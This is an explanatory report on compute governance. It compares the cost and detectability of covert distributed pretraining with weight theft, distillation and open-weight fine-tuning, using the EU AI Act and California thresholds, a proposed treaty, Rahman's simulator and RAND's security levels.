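# Stolen weights, distillation and open-weight fine-tuning as alternatives to covert frontier training

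## What compute rules cover and how a developer could get around them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and computation needed to build and run it. Its main tool is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation, or of chips in one place, above which a rule applies. Regulators can enforce thresholds only against developers they can find. A company or government that wanted a powerful model outside the rules might therefore try to train one in secret by spreading the work over many sites, each too small to attract attention. It might also skip most of the training by using somebody else's finished model, which it could steal, imitate by training on its answers, or download if its makers have published it.

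### How developers make a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that a computer combines with an input to calculate an output. Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, have hundreds of billions of weights or more. In pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, the model processes a very large body of data, typically predicting the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of data to reduce the model's errors. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at a task. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs.

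Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The standard estimate is C = 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes. The 6 is there because each token takes roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights that anyone may download. By this formula, that implies about 16 trillion tokens.

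Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without repeating the work of training it. Rahman treats pretraining as the phase that takes the most computation and is hardest to spread across distant sites, and expects an evader who manages it to find later training relatively easy. Someone who obtains another developer's weights skips pretraining, which is the phase regulators are best placed to notice.

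### Why regulators watch chips and large training runs

Regulators use training computation as a stand-in for what they care about, which is what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would rather limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict those before training. Developers can estimate computation beforehand. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify using computation on the practical ground that it combines the number of weights and the amount of data into one figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that computation is objective, quantifiable and open to early intervention.

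The other attraction of regulating compute is that it is physical. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs in mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Rahman thinks data centres of that kind are impossible to hide from satellites and power-grid monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Dispersed training is an attempt to avoid detection by using smaller sites.

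Computation is a rough measure of danger, and its defenders mostly admit this. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy", and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it mainly as a first filter, since better data and model designs raise capability without more computation. A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take 10^24 in about two years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) already mentions the objection that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

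Regulators can fix that by revising the threshold. A harder problem to fix is that a training threshold applies to whoever trains the model, which leaves open what happens when someone else obtains it.

### The thresholds in law and in one proposed treaty

Two of the most important thresholds are law, one in the EU AI Act, whose consolidated text appears on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, and the other in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Scher and colleagues propose much stricter limits, but no government has adopted them, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

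| Instrument | Status | Line | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; extra safety duties |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Transparency and incident reporting; further duties for large companies |
| Treaty of Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^24 FLOP for a training run | Ban |
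| Same treaty | Proposal | 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models | Ban |
| Same treaty | Proposal | 10^22 FLOP for a training run | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Same treaty | Proposal | Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring |

Neither law forbids training a large model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that place a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP on the EU market must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to the FAQ. It can also apply them to a model trained with less compute if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is a non-binding indication that a model counts as general-purpose.

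In California, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover how they secure unreleased weights. The state will review its definitions every year from 2027. Rahman notes that from October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

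The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is instead meant to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits. The 10^23 FLOP cap would apply to models that existed before the agreement. The European Commission regards that amount of compute as typical for training an entire small general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

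The cluster rule is meant to make the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, with optimistic but realistic settings, a single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. The obvious way around the rule is to train across many unregistered clusters. The draft forbids networking them for that purpose, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". In April 2026 MIRI added a second trigger for registration, 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, to make dispersed training more expensive.

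### Four routes to a model outside the rules

An evader, meaning any actor that seeks a capable model outside the rules, has four main options.

- Covert dispersed pretraining splits a secret run over many sites, each too small to fall under reporting rules, and combines their results over the internet. The evader gets a new model of its own and needs nobody else's.
- Weight theft means copying a developer's unpublished weights without permission. The thief gets the finished model, with whatever pretraining and post-training the victim has paid for.
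- Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The evader needs enough access to question the teacher, but never holds its weights.
- Further training starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The evader adapts it with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and pays only for that.

Compute rules apply very unevenly to stolen weights, distillation and open-weight fine-tuning. In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is still more than the whole treaty allowance for a new model. California counts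 later fine-tuning towards its 10^26-operation threshold, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. On a plain reading, someone who adds a little training to a copied model falls outside that definition.

The treaty goes further, because its definition of a training run includes any process that optimises a model's weights. Fine-tuning and distillation both seem to fall under it, though only the new run's compute counts, not the much larger amount already used to train the original model or the teacher. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone can prevent the use of weights that are already public. Stealing weights breaks other laws, but it doesn't cross a training threshold because it involves no training.

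Three of the four routes thus rely on pretraining that someone else has done, often openly and within the rules. An evader who can copy a finished model may have little reason to pretrain one in secret.

### Who the evaders are and how to compare their options

Whether a developer would train a model secretly depends partly on the rules it wants to avoid. Rahman considers a well-resourced company that would rather not comply with regulation. Such a company already has engineers and chips, but it also has employees who may talk and a business to lose. It has little reason to hide under present law, because a violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, while Rahman estimates that the hardware for a covert run at California's threshold would cost $3.8 billion. Secret pretraining would start to make financial sense only under something closer to a ban.

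A state that breaches an agreement is a harder case than a company because it has its own intelligence services and can undermine the chip inventory on its territory, which no company can do. However, foreign intelligence services would be looking for violations. Scher and colleagues name covert projects backed by treaty members as one of two main threats, the other being countries that never join. Those countries would not be violating the treaty, but they would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions or worse.

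The remaining evader is a private group, such as a criminal organisation or a circle of committed individuals, with far less money and no state to protect it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that private citizens might assemble an unregistered cluster from loose chips. They ask governments only for "reasonable effort" to watch for this, because they expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once the larger clusters are registered.

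Six measures help compare the routes for each of these actors: money, time, people, the chance of discovery, the maximum capability and the chips needed to run the model afterwards. Money is the simplest measure, as long as it includes salaries and access as well as hardware.

If chips, methods and budgets are all improving, a training run that starts later and uses those improvements will outperform a very long one. Rahman uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI for the longest run worth doing, T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as continuous rates. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that growth under the treaty would be 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which raises T to 740 days. A successful slowdown would therefore give evaders more time to train,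 but it would also give inspectors more time to find them.

Staff add to the cost of a covert run and could expose it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. MIRI expects that a dispersed run would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any one of them could report it. That is probably right for the largest runs, but it is much less convincing for a run just above the 10^24 ban, which would need very few sites on Rahman's figures.

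The chances of discovery depend on how long an operation lasts and who could notice it, as well as how many people it involves. A hidden training operation has to escape chip registers and inspections for as long as it runs, so the risk accumulates. Theft may be over quickly, and the party most likely to notice is the victim, who may have no duty to tell anyone. Under SB 53, theft of weights as such counts as a reportable safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

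The capability ceiling is the highest level of capability that a route can reach without large new training. A stolen model is as capable as the original was on the day of the theft, and an open-weight model starts at the level its makers released. That may be enough for an evader who wants what the frontier already offers, but not for one who wants to get ahead of everyone else, which is the case that worries Scher and colleagues most.

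An evader who has a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a single copy fits within the memory that the treaty would leave unregistered. But Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities widely, because running it at scale still takes specialised chips, usually in central clusters, that most actors can't afford. An evader who wants to run thousands of copies needs something like a data centre, which a regulator can look for regardless of how the evader got the weights.

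## What secret pretraining across many small sites would cost

Theft, distillation and open-weight fine-tuning have to cost less than covert pretraining spread across many small sites. Much of the cost of that pretraining arises because chips training a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

### Why developers keep their chips together

A single chip would take too long to train a frontier model, so developers divide each batch of training data among thousands of chips. In the simplest scheme, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The group then calculates a gradient, a list that gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy before starting the next batch. Without the averaging,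 the copies would become different models.

The gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, and the groups exchange it at every update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and took about 235,000 updates to train. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

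Data centres connect their chips with very fast links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026) that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers tens of gigabytes. Computers on the internet manage hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers, and their signals take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to arrive instead of a few microseconds. No machine can start the next step until all the machines have finished the last one, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 chips.

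Even the largest data centres would eventually run into this problem. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, developers could not efficiently use more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a three-month training run, because moving data would start to take up most of the time.

### Letting sites work alone between updates

Low-communication training gives up on keeping the copies identical at every step. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy for a number of steps, H, before it exchanges anything with the others. Suppose there are M sites, the shared weights at the start of a round are θ, and the weights at site m after H steps are θ_m. The sites then average how far each copy has moved:

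Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

An "outer" algorithm then updates θ, treating Δ as an ordinary gradient and including some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site replaces its copy with the new θ and starts again. Since the sites communicate only once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments raised H to 500 with only a small reduction in performance.

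Later versions also cut the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the weights in portions while the chips carry on training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team uses a coordinator that merges whichever sites' updates have arrived, so a site that fails doesn't stop the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, sixteen independent groups did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for a single tightly coupled system. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

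Sites can also send less data each time. SparseLoCo, a newer method related to DiLoCo, transmits only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and rounds each heavily. It adds whatever it left out to the next set of changes, so most of the information arrives eventually.

All of these methods require each site to hold the whole model. A site that can't do so can hold a few of the model's layers and pass its intermediate results to the site with the next few, which is called pipeline parallelism. This sends much more data over the internet, because sites have to exchange results during every training step. Avraham and colleagues made it workable by compressing that data roughly a hundredfold.

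Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change how developers can use chips without reducing how many they need. A dispersed run usually needs more computation than a run on a single well-connected cluster, because training separate copies of the model yields less improvement per operation.

### How Rahman counts the losses

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much more. It models an evader with up to 740 days, ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and sites that all stay below the treaty's original limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Two equations turn the work the chips do into a measure of the model that comes out:

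C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of operations the chips perform on training. Multiplying it by the efficiency factor η, which lies between 0 and 1, gives C_local, the amount of computation that would have achieved as much at a single site. Applying the factor χ, a penalty for a badly proportioned model, then gives quality-equivalent compute, the amount of efficient, single-site training that would produce a model as good as the dispersed run's.

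Up to four losses go into η. Copies of the model drift further apart the longer they train between merges, which causes a loss of 2–10% in the runs Rahman models. Compressing the updates makes them slightly inaccurate, but he puts that loss at only 1%, based on recent experimental results. If the evader splits the model between sites, compressing the intermediate results adds another loss.

The largest loss usually comes simply from merging many copies of the model. Each copy has seen different data and may have found a different way to reduce its errors, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. Rahman compares this to two walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position is on the hill between them. The share of computation that remains useful after this loss ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. At 0.15,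 the evader needs more than six times as much computation to make the same progress.

These estimates rest mainly on experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The experiments compared training with one, two, four and eight copies of a model against ordinary data-parallel training, across a range of model sizes. With eight copies, the error was 3.9% higher for a model of 35 million weights but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Two copies did slightly better than the ordinary method at 2.4 billion. The increase in error therefore grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the size of the model, which helps an evader who can train a large model.

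Small sites make that difficult, and χ accounts for this. For a given amount of computation, the best ratio of training data to weights is often put at about 20 tokens per weight, called the Chinchilla ratio after the model that established it. A small site has limited memory, so an evader with a lot of computation ends up training too small a model on far too much data. Developers overtrain on purpose up to a point, since a smaller model is cheaper to run, and Rahman considers his own penalty too harsh for modest overtraining. His largest runs, however, go 20 to 50 times past the ratio.

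### What the money buys

The table gives Rahman's cheapest configuration for each target. The last column divides the hardware cost by the quality-equivalent compute.

| Target (single-site-equivalent FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-equivalent FLOP | Cost per 10^24 quality-equivalent FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (treaty ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.2 million |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
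| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | $4.8 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 | $12 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | $37 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 | $122 million |
| 10^26 (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | $181 million |

At the smallest scale, a dispersed training run can break the treaty's ban with only two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, and it wastes almost no computation on a badly proportioned model. Most of Rahman's case for worrying about dispersed training rests on figures like these.

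Returns then diminish sharply. The $3.8 billion run costs about 42 times as much as the $91 million run. Single-site-equivalent compute rises about fivefold, from 2.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, but quality-equivalent compute rises only about 2.7-fold, from 7.8 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. Even the step from $31 million to $91 million looks like poor value, since it triples the cost for 22% more quality-equivalent compute.

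Rahman finds that the 10^25 run costs about three times as much as it would at a single site. Prices depend heavily on internet speed. For this run, the price falls from $31 million to $13 million at one gigabit per second and rises to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. The memory limit that MIRI added to its treaty proposal would raise the $31 million price by roughly half.

The EU and California thresholds apply to the operations a developer performs, while Rahman's targets count only what remains after the efficiency loss. Dividing by his efficiency factor shows that the $441 million run performs about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than twice California's threshold, to produce a model that would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations without the efficiency loss. An evader would therefore cross California's threshold for much less than $3.8 billion, but the model would have much less effective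 training than the threshold suggests.

Frontier models have taken far more computation to train than these models. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, released in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about a thousand times as much computation as the largest internet runs, which would put it at several times 10^26 FLOP. The computation used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year at the time, so current runs are probably larger still.

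On this measure, the evader's $3.8 billion buys the equivalent of GPT-4's training computation. The resulting model should be better than GPT-4, because training methods have improved much since then. The comparison with GPT-5 is also slightly unfair to the evader, because OpenAI may well have overtrained its models too, and its figure isn't reduced for that. But the gap is more than threefold for GPT-5 and far larger for Grok 4. Rahman's own quality figures don't support his conclusion that dispersed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models".

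### How far anyone has got

The largest completed run for which Rahman gives a computation figure is that of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe in *Covenant-72B* (2026). The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half the treaty's ban threshold, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. 0G Labs (2026), a company that builds infrastructure for decentralised AI, says it trained a model with 107 billion weights eight months earlier, but that claim is about the model's size, not the computation used to train it.

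Anyone could contribute chips to Covenant-72B, and at least 70 participants did, with an average of 17 contributing to each update. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over an ordinary internet connection, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. In an earlier internet run, which trained the 10-billion-weight model INTELLECT-1, the chips were working 82% of the time, with pauses of more than eight minutes. Lidin and colleagues compressed their updates by a factor of 146. Rahman's simulator had originally assumed a factor of 16, and he raised his assumption to match.

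The quality of the model is harder to judge. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6% with nearly twice as much training data. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. Rahman takes the result as support for his simulator, but Lidin and colleagues used newer data and a different training recipe, which could have hidden a substantial loss from dispersal. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. In a better-matched comparison, Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with a centrally trained model of similar date and computation.

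Covenant-72B doesn't quite test the treaty's limit either, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. By the chip speeds Rahman lists, that is about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a site could have without registering.

Training has also worked on smaller machines. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-weight model in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The run reached 63% of the efficiency of a data centre, even though participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. By the standard formula, it took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fifteenth of the compute used for Covenant-72B.

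According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised training runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If that continued and the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that developers will gather enough chips for it this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Decentralised networks that pay their participants can grow much larger, as Bitcoin has, with some $30 billion of equipment.

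This forecast applies only partly to a secret run. Kryś and colleagues distinguish decentralised training, in which a community contributes the chips, from distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates many sites. A covert developer would normally use distributed training and could buy its own chips, so a shortage of volunteers wouldn't stop it. But it would have to hide those chips, which the volunteers never had to do. It could still use the methods that the public projects publish.

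### How far the estimates stretch the evidence

Rahman acknowledges that his main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, but he applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times more copies. He also extrapolates the formula for the best balance of weights and data, which was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. He says that dispersed training might therefore turn out better or worse than his quality figures suggest.

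The effect of splitting the model between sites is especially uncertain. With eight stages and cautious assumptions about compression, the intermediate results alone would reduce efficiency by 44%, and at 2,000 sites the quality-equivalent compute would be about half of Rahman's best guess.

Epoch AI extrapolated more simply from the experiments of Charles and colleagues and estimated a smaller loss of efficiency. Going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training computation. If that pattern continued, training across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as training at one. Rahman's simulator shows a loss of that size at only 625 sites. His estimate looks cautious by comparison, but no one has come close to testing either figure, and new methods could make both obsolete.

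I trust the lower rows of the cost table least. Passing 10^24 FLOP with a few sites would take only about twice the computation used to train Covenant-72B, with fewer participants.

### Costs beyond the hardware

Rahman prices chips, servers and networking, which leaves out electricity, buildings and most of what turns a collection of hardware into a useful model.

Data is the most serious omission for the largest runs. Rahman assumes that the evader never repeats text, and he acknowledges that this would take tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has assembled from the open web. His own table implies an even larger number. At 10^26 FLOP, the model has 180 billion weights and trains at 51 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to weights. That is around 200 trillion tokens, more than ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. An evader would have to repeat data many times, and each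 repetition would teach the model less.

Failed experiments cost money too. Charles and colleagues warn that DiLoCo has extra settings that may be too expensive to tune on large models. Their formulas predicted good settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights, which should save an evader some trials, but nobody has checked them at hundreds of billions. Lidin and colleagues had to adjust their training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and again when progress stalled near the end. They also tested a checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from another internet project. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing among the four answers would get 25%. The checkpoint had already processed 1.2 trillion tokens, so a team can use a great deal of computation on a dispersed run and gain little from it.

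For the $1.6 million run, two years' pay for even a few of the people who make these adjustments would probably exceed the cost of the hardware. Rahman expects a large run to need a much bigger team to buy, install and repair the equipment than a single data centre would.

A pretrained model also needs post-training. The chat version of Covenant-72B took only another 14.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning, about 1% of the pretraining data, and was roughly comparable to chat models from the Llama 2 era. Frontier developers do much more post-training than that, which costs money even if it is easier to disperse across sites.

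The budget has no separate item for secrecy, but secrecy affects the other items. A covert developer can't recruit openly or rely on ordinary suppliers and cloud contracts, and it may have to abandon a site at short notice. It may also prefer a shorter run, to lower the risk of discovery. Rahman argues that six-month runs would still be well above the thresholds, but that must mean buying more chips, because the two sites in his cheapest example would reach only about a third of the treaty's limit in that time.

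The 740-day schedule also depends on the treaty's slowdown. Someone evading today's EU or California rules would have only about four and a half months. Finishing in that time would take more than five times the hardware in the table, and the extra sites would bring further losses.

### Are the fears overstated?

In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own data centres capable of frontier training, even if they spread it over several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already collect data about their customers' use and could share it to catch anyone who splits a run among several providers. The article adds that connecting secret sites would require large fibre-optic construction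 projects, which would be easy to spot.

The argument that training across many small sites requires dedicated fibre is weaker than it was. Covenant-72B used ordinary internet connections, and Rahman's runs need only 100 megabits per second. Dedicated fibre matters more for companies that want to link enormous data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an illustrative 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen such sites, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

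The argument about ownership is much stronger. By Rahman's figures, a run at 10^26 FLOP would take about 75,000 chips, and few organisations could buy that many without attracting attention. But the argument fails at the treaty's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, where 32 chips are enough. Heim and Pilz were discussing frontier models, whereas the treaty would also ban models far below the frontier.

Rahman replies that developers may be willing to pay the extra cost once rules start to constrain them, and that the enforcement gap is "actively growing" as research continues. The jump from 16-fold to 146-fold compression and Google's continuing work on DiLoCo support him. Chip registries and inspections could narrow the gap again, but regulators can't rely on the distance between sites alone to make dispersed training impractical.

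Evaders can become more capable without catching up, however, because better methods and cheaper chips also help developers with large data centres, who don't incur the penalty for dispersal. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect those companies to keep their lead. Only a treaty that held them back would remove that advantage, and their existing models would remain targets for anyone who preferred to copy one.

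## Stealing the weights of a finished model

Someone who copies a frontier developer's weights gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, treats weights as an AI company's crown jewels because they combine its computation, data and research methods. Reproducing a model takes all three, but using a stolen copy takes only hardware for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, the plan of how its weights fit together. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

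### What a thief gets and what stays behind

A stolen copy of a model is as capable as the original, but the developer cannot monitor how people use it, close their accounts or withdraw it. Many safeguards are part of the weights, so the thief copies them too, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version widely.

The thief may even get a model that no customer can use. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model, Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 50.3% for its Mythos 5, according to the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, so it isn't necessarily better at everything. But an evader who can only query public models or download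 published ones has no access to it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, therefore recommends that companies identify internal models that pose more risk than their best public one and protect those more strongly by default.

However, the thief gets only one version of the model. The developer continues post-training and trains successors, and the thief has to break in again to get the newer versions. The weights also don't include the software that turns a model into a product, such as tools for searching files or running programs. That software can leak separately. Attacksurfaceai reports that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming application.

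Know-how is harder to steal than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes it as spread across code, documents, conversations and the minds of staff. A thief can learn some of it from the weights. The rest matters because training methods improve quickly. Two years after a theft, the developer might be able to train a model as good as the stolen one with a small fraction of the computation, while a thief who had learned nothing about the new methods would still have only the old model.

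### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably stop those attacks.

| Attack and matching level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Examples of what the level demands |
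|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | Standard commercial security, access logs |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hacker | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Best practice throughout the company; weights only on servers |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicate, terrorist group or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Few people with access; software that makes copying difficult |
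| OC4, SL4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5, SL5 | Most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have far less money and expertise, but they already have access. RAND also estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, so a frontier developer should regard an OC4 attack as an ordinary risk.

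Experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less certain than the scale makes them look. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies.

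RAND argues that weights are easier to protect than other secrets, partly because the files are so large that copying them should be easier to notice or prevent. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggests that compression makes file size a weaker obstacle than defenders had assumed.

### What an attack costs compared with training

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. An OC4 operation would cost up to $10 million, about an eighth of GPT-4's training cost. An OC5 operation could cost more than training either model, so a state would probably spend that much only on something it couldn't get another way, such as an unreleased model or several years' advantage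 over a rival.

These budgets are for one attempt, which may fail. If an attempt costs B and succeeds with probability p, and the attacker keeps trying until one succeeds, the expected cost is

expected cost = B / p

Rahman's largest covert run needs $3.8 billion of hardware and produces a model with less effective training than GPT-5. Stealing a frontier model at $10 million an attempt would be cheaper on average if more than about one attempt in 380 succeeded. At $1 billion an attempt, the success rate would have to exceed 26%. For an evader with modest aims, Rahman's cheapest run, at 10^25 FLOP, needs $31 million of hardware. Theft at $10 million an attempt would then be cheaper on average only if about a third of attempts succeeded, although the thief would end up with a much better model.

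The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. In practice, a failure may prompt the victim to improve its defences, or lead to arrests or retaliation. For a state that has promised not to build such a model, the consequences of getting caught could be far worse than losing the money spent on the operation.

RAND's budgets also leave out most of the resources that make an attacker capable. A budget of $10 million would give a hundred people $100,000 each for a year's work, with nothing left for equipment. That is plausible only because an OC4 attacker already has "vast infrastructure" and the resources of a state. RAND points out that states develop their tools once and use them many times, so one more operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. A company that wanted to evade compute rules couldn't expect to match an intelligence agency just by spending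 $10 million.

### How secure developers are now

Frontier developers say much more about the protection they intend to provide than about how well it works. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, the attackers covered by this standard include criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This roughly matches RAND's OC3. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard against theft by states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

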